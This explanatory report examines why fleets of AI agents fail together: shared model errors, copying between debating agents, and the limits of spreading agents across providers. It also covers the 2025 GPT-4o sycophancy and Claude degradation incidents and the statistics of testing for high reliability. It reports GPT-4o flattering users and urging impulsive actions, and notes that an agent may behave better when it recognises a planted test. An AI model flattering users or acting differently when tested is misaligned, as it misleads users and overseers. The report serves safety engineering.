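*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes a similar point about groups that vote. If agents copy one another on a fixed share of questions and answer the rest independently, a bigger group keeps improving on the rest even after its effective number stops growing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which applies the formula to panels of AI judges, warns that the 1/r ceiling assumes every pair is equally correlated, so it isn't a general limit. The formula is therefore useful for testing whether a fleet is anywhere near independent, but it poorly predicts how bad the fleet's worst day will be.

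### How often models make the same mistakes

Most studies of shared errors give several models the same questions and compare the wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger group of 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

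Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure can't be used as r in the formula because it measures how often two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong answer, not how often they go wrong on the same question. People and models are also both more likely to pick some wrong options than others.

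The same researchers had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen independently. Part of this gap is justified because good judges would also agree on who is unqualified, so shared mistakes excluded at most 20% of applicants.

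*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives correlations that do fit the formula. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on a question is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Between pairs of models, the errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. The result was almost the same after Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose answers the models may have seen in training.

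By the formula, three such models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro's figure of about 1.3 is the most that any number of such models can count as. He compares the models' correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

That comparison probably exaggerates how similar the models' reasoning is. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would differ from both forecasts by the same amount. Any two sensible forecasters share some error from unpredictable outcomes. Such outcomes don't explain all of the models' error, though, since the Metaculus community had an average squared error of 0.084 and the models 0.161 to 0.183. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes".

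A panel of judges is a more direct test of whether redundancy works. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual skill would have reached about 94%.

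Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so some of these errors are judgment calls. But even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

Overlapping training data is a plausible reason why rival companies' models would make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies several models trained on one dataset and separates errors caused by chance in the training process from errors caused by gaps in the data. Retraining can fix the first kind but not the second, because every model lacks the same information. If a certain kind of case makes up 1 in 1,000 examples, a dataset of 3,000 examples has a 5% chance of containing none, and then every model trained on it may fail on such cases. The paper's proof concerns simple classifiers, but companies that train on much the same public internet could plausibly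 share gaps too.

Redundancy still has some value. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program. Those programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues used AI coding agents and varied the agent, the model and the programming language. They ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared bugs came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

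The researchers then let every possible trio of programs vote. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and a trio on 131. If the programs' failures had been independent, a typical trio would have failed less than once. Correlated failures removed most of the theoretical benefit, but the threefold improvement is still worth having, and 68% of the trios never failed.

Choosing models for their differences can make a group slightly more reliable. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models write by compressing pairs of their answers with ordinary file-compression methods. Two texts that compress much better together than apart share structure. Models that differed more by this measure were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks, but the association was weak, with an average correlation of −0.216. Groups of five models chosen for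 their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

All these studies test every model on the same questions. A company's 10,000 agents usually work on 10,000 different jobs, so a mistake that depends on the details of one job affects only that job. On an ordinary day, the correlation across such a fleet is probably far below 0.39. It rises when something affects all the jobs at once, such as an update, a false news story or an outage, and a benchmark can't measure how often that happens.

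### Agents that copy one another

Agents in the same system often read each other's work, which can correlate failures that would otherwise be mostly independent. In another of Reid and colleagues' imagined cases, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". Three other agents then do their own jobs correctly using that number. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent books overtime at the factory, and the logistics agent hires a fleet of trucks.

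How far such an error spreads depends on how many other agents each failed agent brings down. If each failure causes an average of 0.5 more, a single failure leads to an average of two in total. At 0.9, it leads to ten. Above one, the failure can spread through much of the fleet. In a simple model with random contacts and an average of 1.5, a single failure has a 58% chance of starting a runaway spread, which takes down about 58% of the agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proves there is a sharp threshold at one, much like the one an overloaded service can cross.

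Experiments with debating agents show the copying directly. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading its teammates' answers. On difficult math word problems, 30 debating agents produced about as much variety as 1.8 independent ones. When agents reconsidered only their own answers, they produced about as much variety as six independent ones.

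Debate corrected some individual errors, but the teams did no better than agents that had checked their own work alone. On a hard multiple-choice test, 30 debaters counted as about 1.2 independent agents. Copying was mostly not the cause on that test, because the agents agreed almost completely before reading each other's answers. Of the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different model families raised the ceiling. They tested mainly small models, and larger ones may contradict each other more or less readily.

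Many companies have one agent check another's work, and this has the same weakness, since both roles often use the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another and ordinary software scored the results. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. This figure combines shared blind spots with errors passed along in the handoff. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures, and once the models differed, choosing a different vendor made no further difference.

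### Whether several providers are enough

That last result bears on the precaution of spreading agents over several companies' models. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, argue that this misses the main source of correlation. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each model would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between a share's price and its true value, and compared what was left.

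These residuals were more similar between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company had no significant effect on the similarity. Averaging over many models reduced the residual variance to about half that of a single model, and adding more models could not reduce it further.

The researchers also simulated a market for a single stock, with AI traders, traders who bought and sold at random, and a market maker who quoted prices. When the AI traders had accurate information, their similarity helped because they all pushed the price toward its true value. Then every trader received eight comments a round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value rose to five to seven times the gap that random traders alone produced.

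The evidence that providers don't matter is thinner than the evidence for the shared-misinformation effect:

- Seven models make 21 pairs, and few of the pairs came from the same company. The paper lists eight models, two each from four companies, and any seven of those include only three same-company pairs. A real provider effect could easily go unnoticed in three pairs.
- Each simulated market used one AI model at a time alongside the random traders. Ross and colleagues never ran a market with several companies' models in it.
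- All the AI traders started with the same cash and shares and read the same comments. The researchers identify the identical starting portfolios as the main source of correlation that mixing models can't remove. Real investors have different holdings, rules and sources of news.

Real markets could also be worse than the simulation, for example if traders use borrowed money and have to sell when prices fall. Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Those programs were far simpler than language models. The theoretical analysis in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* finds that some shared risk remains even if every agent uses a different model and suffers its own independent shocks. The risk remains as long as conditions affect how strongly the agents react, for instance if turbulence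 makes all of them quicker to act.

Other studies support the weaker claim that changing providers does little to reduce shared mistakes. Spiro's three models came from three different companies. In Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies, after accounting for accuracy and, in the larger set, architecture.

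A second provider would protect an agent's owner against most outages, withdrawn models and bad updates, because those usually affect only one company. It would help much less against a false story that can mislead every model. A company with agents at three providers should therefore treat them as nearly independent for availability, but expect little more protection against errors of judgment than one provider would give.

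### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a fault in one model's behavior reached a large number of users. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

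The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, as a cloud provider would. Those users liked it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and launched anyway. A staged rollout catches only the faults that somebody measures. OpenAI measured whether users were pleased, and a flattering model is good at pleasing users. Similarly, Azure's health checks passed a bad configuration in October 2025 because the servers looked healthy when checked.

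The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. To reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt that night, the standing instructions the model reads before every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

### Anthropic's degraded answers

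Anthropic's problems lasted much longer. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The models' weights had not changed.

**Misrouted requests.** From August 5, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic sent far more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Retrying helps when failures are independent, but it would often have failed for these users.

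On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The models then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious syntax errors in code.

In late August, Anthropic also released new code for choosing each next word. It believed the code fixed the cause of an earlier problem, so it removed a workaround from December 2024. The workaround had been hiding a defect in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. Without the workaround, the models sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

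| | Reached users | Fix or rollback | Time until then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's flattery | April 24–25 | Instructions changed April 27; rollback finished about April 29 | 3 days to reduce it, about 5 to end it |
| Claude: misrouting | August 5 | Fix released September 4; on Anthropic's and Google's platforms by September 16 | 30 days, then 12 more |
| Claude: corrupted text | August 25 | Rolled back September 2 | 8 days |
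| Claude: compiler bug | August 25–26 | Rolled back September 4 for one model, September 12 for another | About 10 and 18 days |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the problem look like random variation. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

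The misrouting was hard to detect in its first weeks, when it affected 0.8% of requests. If Claude normally succeeded on 90% of tasks and failed on every misrouted one, its overall success rate would have fallen only to 89.3%. By a rough calculation, Anthropic would have needed to score about 28,000 tasks from before the change and 28,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. That is about 40 times as many as for the drop from 90% to 85% considered earlier. The decline was much larger than average for users who kept reaching the wrong servers.

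Variety in Anthropic's systems limited the damage. It runs Claude on three makes of chip, and customers can also reach the models through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The corrupted text didn't affect those outside platforms. Misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. For these faults, the same model on another company's servers would have been a good backup, but it wouldn't have helped if the fault had been in the model's weights.

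The AI failures took longer to notice than the cloud outages. Microsoft's monitoring raised an alarm 14 minutes after customers in Sweden first had trouble, but OpenAI took about two days and Anthropic several weeks, even with users reporting the problem. Most of those users read the answers and could complain, but a fleet of unsupervised agents would have no such readers. Suppose 10,000 agents each handled 50 refund requests a day, and an overly agreeable model made them wrongly approve 2% of the requests. In four days they would make 40,000 bad payments.

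These incidents also suggest that one shared failure in 27 years is too optimistic for agents that depend on a single provider. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, and it had to withdraw one. With so few updates, the true rate of faulty ones could plausibly be from under 1% to about 70%, and most faulty updates would do less harm than a complete failure. But if one major update in 50 were faulty and a provider released five a year, all its customers' agents would share a faulty update about once a decade.

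## Safeguards and testing needed to run agents without human fallback

Cloud providers can't prevent every faulty update, so they try to catch them early and limit the damage. Cloudflare is a well-documented recent case because it published a plan after its outages in late 2025 and a report when it finished the work. Most of the safeguards depend on a fast, trustworthy signal that something has gone wrong, or on actions that engineers can undo, and AI agents often lack one or both, although software usually has them.

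### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

Cloudflare releases new software first to its own employees' traffic, then to free customers, then to growing shares of everyone else. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that each team has to define in advance what counts as a failed step and what happens next. If a step fails, the system returns to the previous version without waiting for a person.

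Configuration changes used to skip all of this and reach 90% of servers within seconds, a speed that Cloudflare now considers rarely necessary. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that a system called Snapstone now packages most of these changes and releases them in the same gradual way. The company expects that a bad bot file like the one in November 2025 would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

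Staged rollouts work for cloud services because a crashing server produces errors within seconds. An agent that issues a wrong refund produces no error, so someone has to score the agent's work before a rollout can move to its next step. Detecting a fall in success from 90% to 85% takes about 690 scored results from each version. At two minutes per result, scoring both versions takes 46 hours per step. A five-step rollout would occupy one person for about six weeks, unless software can do the scoring.

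AWS's *Design principles* for agents recommend explicit gates and staged rollouts for changes to prompts, tools and models, and automatic repair only "where safe". An agent's owner can gate and stage model changes only if the AI provider lets customers choose when to switch models. Otherwise the provider decides what counts as failure, as OpenAI did when it released a flattering model that its test users liked.

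Rollback has a different weakness. It restores the software but not whatever the software changed. Cloudflare's February 2026 outage went on for more than four hours after an engineer stopped the runaway cleanup task that caused it. Engineers restored about 800 of the 1,100 blocks of customers' addresses fairly quickly, according to Tuber and Trumic. The other 300 had also lost their settings, which engineers had to send out again to every machine. Cloudflare plans to take snapshots of this data so that it can return any customer to a working version almost at once.

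Saving the old state before every action lets an agent's owner undo changes to databases, files and calendars, but it can't bring back an email that someone has read or money that the recipient has withdrawn. AWS's *Appendix A* lists 150 practices for running agents, including versioning an agent's behavior so that it can be rolled back and using "idempotent" actions, which have the same effect however often the agent repeats them. If every payment carries a unique number, for example, an agent that restarts halfway through a job can't pay the same bill twice.

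### Isolated cells and limits on one change

Some providers split a service into cells, independent copies that each serve some of the customers, so that a fault in one copy affects only that copy's customers. Cloudflare has done this with Workers, the service that runs customers' own code. Changes go first to a copy that serves only free customers, and they reach the most critical copies more slowly. The deployment process for Workers ran more than 50 times in one week in April 2026, often enough to need this protection.

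Each cell, or group of agents, needs its own passwords and access to only some customers' records, so that a confused or hijacked agent can't touch the rest. This safeguard transfers well to agents because it relies on ordinary access control, not on the agent's judgment. Agents in separate cells can still make the same mistake if they run on the same model, but a company can update one cell at a time and check its work before updating the next. AWS warns that agents tend to pick up unrelated tools over time, which widens their "failure radius".

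Providers also limit how much one process may change. After the February outage, Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker that would halt changes happening too fast or too broadly. The runaway task was withdrawing about 22 address blocks a minute. A breaker set to trip at 50 withdrawals would have stopped it in a little over two minutes, with 50 blocks unreachable instead of 1,100.

Limiting how many actions agents can take is probably the most useful cloud safeguard for them, because it doesn't require detecting that an action is wrong. Ordinary software outside the agent only has to count deletions, refunds or emails. The company needs to know its normal volume and set a limit for the whole fleet, since 10,000 agents that may each make ten refunds a day can make 100,000 together.

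However, a limit doesn't catch slow errors. Suppose a fleet handles 500,000 refund requests a day and normally approves 100,000 of them. If an overly agreeable model wrongly approves another 10,000, the total of 110,000 is still below a limit of 120,000. Google Cloud advises setting circuit breakers for AI systems on measures such as error rates and delays, but an agent that quickly approves bad refunds would look healthy on both.

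### Working through failures, and causing them on purpose

Cloud engineers try to design services that keep working when the control plane is down. In one version, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale", a server that can't read its new settings keeps using the old ones. If it has no old settings, it either "fails open", letting traffic through with reduced functions, or "fails closed", refusing traffic. Cloudflare's teams reviewed each case and chose between the two in advance.

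An agent that loses its AI model has no old decisions to fall back on, so its owner also has to choose in advance what it will do. An agent that sorts complaints can let them queue. A fraud-screening agent has no harmless option, since failing open lets thieves through and failing closed stops honest customers from paying. Google Cloud suggests falling back to a simpler model or to stored data. But if the main model is available 99.46% of the time, the fallback handles only about one case for every 184 the main model handles, so the owner will know much less about how often the fallback goes wrong.

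Staff also need access to their tools during an outage. Cloudflare's engineers reached their internal tools through the company's own security products, so a network-wide failure could lock out the people trying to fix it. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services. By the same reasoning, an agent's off switch, logs and undo tools shouldn't depend on the AI service that runs the agent.

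Such backups can fail too. One way to find out is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately switch off a server or cut a connection and check whether the rest of the system keeps working. Someone has to be ready to end the experiment if it doesn't. Cloudflare ran a similar test with its staff on April 7, 2026, when more than 200 people practiced using the emergency access.

Rabanser and colleagues injected tool failures into agents' work, and the agents coped well. False information that looks normal is a harder test because, unlike a broken tool, it triggers no error. A company could plant invoices with wrong amounts among the real ones and count how many the agent pays. This would measure silent failures directly, which almost no other test does. It would cover only the errors its designers thought of, and an agent that recognizes a planted case may behave better than usual.

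Cloudflare has also written its lessons into a set of engineering rules, and AI reviewers check all its code against them. The company believes the rules would have blocked the changes behind both 2025 outages. This is probably true, but it is weak evidence of how well the rules work, because Cloudflare wrote them after seeing what went wrong. People review the changes that the AI reviewers flag. AWS's practices for agents also assume that people are available, for example to approve important actions and take over difficult cases. AWS's *Reliability* cautions that an agent that works perfectly in testing may behave unpredictably in real use.

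### The rule of three

A company that wants to remove the human fallback needs evidence about how often the agent fails. The simplest evidence is a run of trials without a failure.

If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials in a row are clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is about 5% when np is 3.0. If the rate were above 3/n, the test would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

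| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Staff time to check them, at two minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100,000 hours, or about 55 working years |

Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion hours. Testing a system against that target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years if only one copy were running.

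If the agent fails once during the test, the company needs about 4.7 million trials instead of three million to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in ten million actions is ten times better than required, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million trials.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

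In 1993, as software was taking over the controls of aircraft, Butler and Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would expect to wait for one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

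They then asked whether fixing bugs along the way would shorten the wait. In an earlier experiment, engineers had removed bugs from a program one by one, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. (The match with the figure from the rule of three is a coincidence.)

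The remaining option was redundancy. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and the system takes the majority answer, it would fail only about three times in a trillion runs, provided the failures are independent. Testers could measure each program's failure rate and calculate the system's rate from those, without having to test for it directly. But the calculation assumes independence, and Butler and Finelli showed why testers can't check that assumption either.

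Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Testers who saw none would conclude that the programs were independent and calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

There was already evidence that the assumption is wrong. In the 1986 missile-launch experiment, described in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

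Given their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification, and all the common faults they analyzed appeared in programs from both universities.

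The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little work experience. Some supporters of the technique criticized the experiment, and the researchers published a rebuttal. They had concluded only that calculations assuming independence overstate the benefit of redundant programs, not that redundant programs are useless. When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, joint failures were 3.7 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, compared with ten times for the students' programs. Neither group's programs failed independently, but the lower ratio doesn't show that AI agents are more independent than people, because the two groups of programs had different mixes of faults.

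Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took a different route to the same conclusion. They asked what a person with no prior knowledge of a system should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Their answer for the chance that it runs another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

For an observer without strong prior beliefs, 1,000 hours without a failure imply a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 9% chance of another 10,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion first. Strong prior beliefs can justify more confidence, but that confidence then comes mostly from the beliefs rather than the test.

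They also found that testing and fixing bring diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, the average time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold while total test time grew almost 12-fold. Testers find the frequent faults first, and the rest take longer and longer to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

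The aviation target is not excessively cautious. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a critical system averaging one failure per billion hours still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

### Replies to the argument

AI agents are cheap to copy, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that each copy on test is expensive. A fleet of 10,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day can complete three million trials in about seven hours. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for slow systems that testers can run faster than in normal use. A system that makes one decision a day needs about 400 million test decisions to reach their aviation target. If a simulated decision takes an agent one minute, 10,000 copies would finish in about a month.

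The number of trials is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that the doubt had moved to the test itself, including the "oracle", or whatever decides that an answer is right. If the oracle detects only half of the errors, three million clean trials rule out only a failure rate of one in 500,000 instead of one in a million. More trials can't reveal a kind of error that the oracle never detects.

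Parallel trials also aren't independent when agents share a model. Running 10,000 agents for one day gives 10,000 agent-days of experience but only one day's worth of updates, news and attacks. To show that shared triggers disable the whole fleet less than once in 10,000 days, a company would need 30,000 days, or 82 years, without such a failure, however many agents it runs.

Formal proof uses mathematics instead of testing, so it does not depend on test statistics. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not do so yet. By 2011 they judged that the tools had improved, but that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property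 turned out to be false.

Formal proof can cover the ordinary software around an agent, but not everything the agent does, because nobody can write a formal description of good judgment. A company could prove that its payment program never pays anyone who isn't on an approved list, whatever the agent requests. The remaining risk is that the list is wrong, and checking the list is a much smaller task.

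A long operating record is the most convincing evidence of reliability, but it is available only after a system has been in use for years. Littlewood and Strigini's example was the Bell telephone system, whose switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Nobody could have justified confidence in that figure before the switches went into service, so the first customers carried the risk. An agent's owner can reduce this risk by having the agent only propose actions at first, which builds up a record while a person can still catch its mistakes.

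The other reply is to require less reliability from the software. Guidance for Britain's nuclear industry didn't let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed more had to add a separate safety mechanism. Showing that an agent meets that rate takes 30,000 trials without a failure, which many companies could manage. If the agent then attempts a harmful payment in one of every 10,000 tasks, and a fixed spending limit stops 999 out of 1,000 of those payments, a harmful payment gets through in about one task in ten million. This calculation also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but a spending limit and a language model have little in common, so the assumption is safer here than for two models.

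Many later writers credited Littlewood and Strigini with the claim that nobody can prove a failure rate below a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini denied setting a fixed limit, because it depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

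### How updates and new conditions weaken old evidence

All of this assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a repair undermines the earlier record, because it may introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one. The only way to regain confidence is to run the repaired system for a long time.

AI models change often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, or one every 73 days. At that pace, an agent that takes 50 important actions a day completes 3,650 between updates. Even if all of them are correct, that record rules out only failure rates above about one in 1,200.

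Earlier updates give a little evidence about whether the next one will be good. Littlewood and Strigini estimated that a development method that has succeeded n times out of n has an (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) chance of succeeding again. By that formula, after ten good updates in a row, the eleventh has about an 8% chance of being bad.

A company can avoid much of the work of checking a new model by keeping its old test cases. Suppose the previous model passed three million checked cases, and the new model takes the same action in 99.5% of them. Staff then have to check only the 15,000 cases where the two models differ. This works only if the company can tell whether two actions are the same and the new model was not trained on those cases.

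Past cases also become weaker evidence when conditions change. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Suppose an agent never fails on easy cases and fails once in 1,000 hard ones. In a pilot where 1% of cases are hard, it fails once in 100,000 cases. If hard cases later rise to 10% of the work, the unchanged agent fails once in 10,000. Similarly, the Windows fix behind Microsoft's day-long email outage had run for more than three months before a combination of traffic and capacity triggered the failure.

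### A worked example: reversible and irreversible changes

Suppose a company wants an agent to manage its customer accounts without supervision, taking 1,000 actions a day, or 365,000 a year. The company will accept an average loss of $5,000 a year from the agent's mistakes.

If the agent is only allowed to edit records, and the company keeps the old versions for 30 days, a mistake costs perhaps $20 in staff time to undo. The company can tolerate 250 mistakes a year, or one in 1,460 actions. By the rule of three, showing that the agent meets this rate takes 3 × 1,460 = 4,380 trials without a mistake.

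If the agent may delete accounts permanently, a mistake might cost $50,000. The company can tolerate one such mistake every ten years, which at 1,000 actions a day is one in 3.65 million actions, so the test needs almost 11 million trials without a mistake.

The table adds two variations. In one, the actions are reversible but staff miss 1% of the mistakes within the 30 days, and each missed mistake costs $50,000. In the other, the agent makes only ten deletions a day.

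| | Reversible edits | Reversible, 1% of mistakes noticed too late | Permanent deletions, 1,000 a day | Permanent deletions, 10 a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost of a mistake | $20 | about $520 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Mistakes allowed per year | 250 | about 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1 in 1,460 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 3.65 million | 1 in 36,500 |
| Clean trials needed | 4,380 | 114,000 | 11 million | 110,000 |
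| Staff time to check them | 146 hours | 3,800 hours | 365,000 hours | 3,650 hours |
| Time to collect them from live work | 4.4 days | 114 days | 30 years | 30 years |

The last row assumes that the agent proposes actions and a person decides on each one. For the reversible edits, a company could finish the test in a week and repeat it after every update. If 1% of mistakes go unnoticed, the test takes 114 days, longer than the 73 days between updates in the GPT-4o example.

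For deletions, the live test takes 30 years at either volume. The number of trials needed is three times the yearly actions divided by the mistakes allowed per year. With 0.1 mistakes allowed per year, the agent always needs 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 years of its own workload. Cutting the volume still helps, because a person can approve ten deletions a day in 20 minutes. This takes about 120 hours a year, while a test on prepared cases takes 3,650 hours and may need to be partly repeated after each update.

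The $5,000 budget is an average, and a shared fault could use up many years of it at once. If a bad update made every action wrong for one day, the damage would be $20,000 for the reversible agent, $500,000 for the agent with ten deletions a day, and $50 million for the agent with 1,000. A daily limit is therefore worth having even after a successful test.

The company can often make a deletion reversible by hiding the account for 30 days before erasing it. This saves more testing if people notice more of the mistakes in that time. If the company also notifies each customer, and only 0.1% of mistakes then go unnoticed, the average mistake costs about $70 and the agent needs about 15,000 clean trials, or 15 days of live work. For this agent, better detection is worth far more than extra testing.

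Some actions can't be delayed, such as medical advice that a patient follows at once. For these, the company has to keep a person approving each one or accept a risk that it can't measure in advance.
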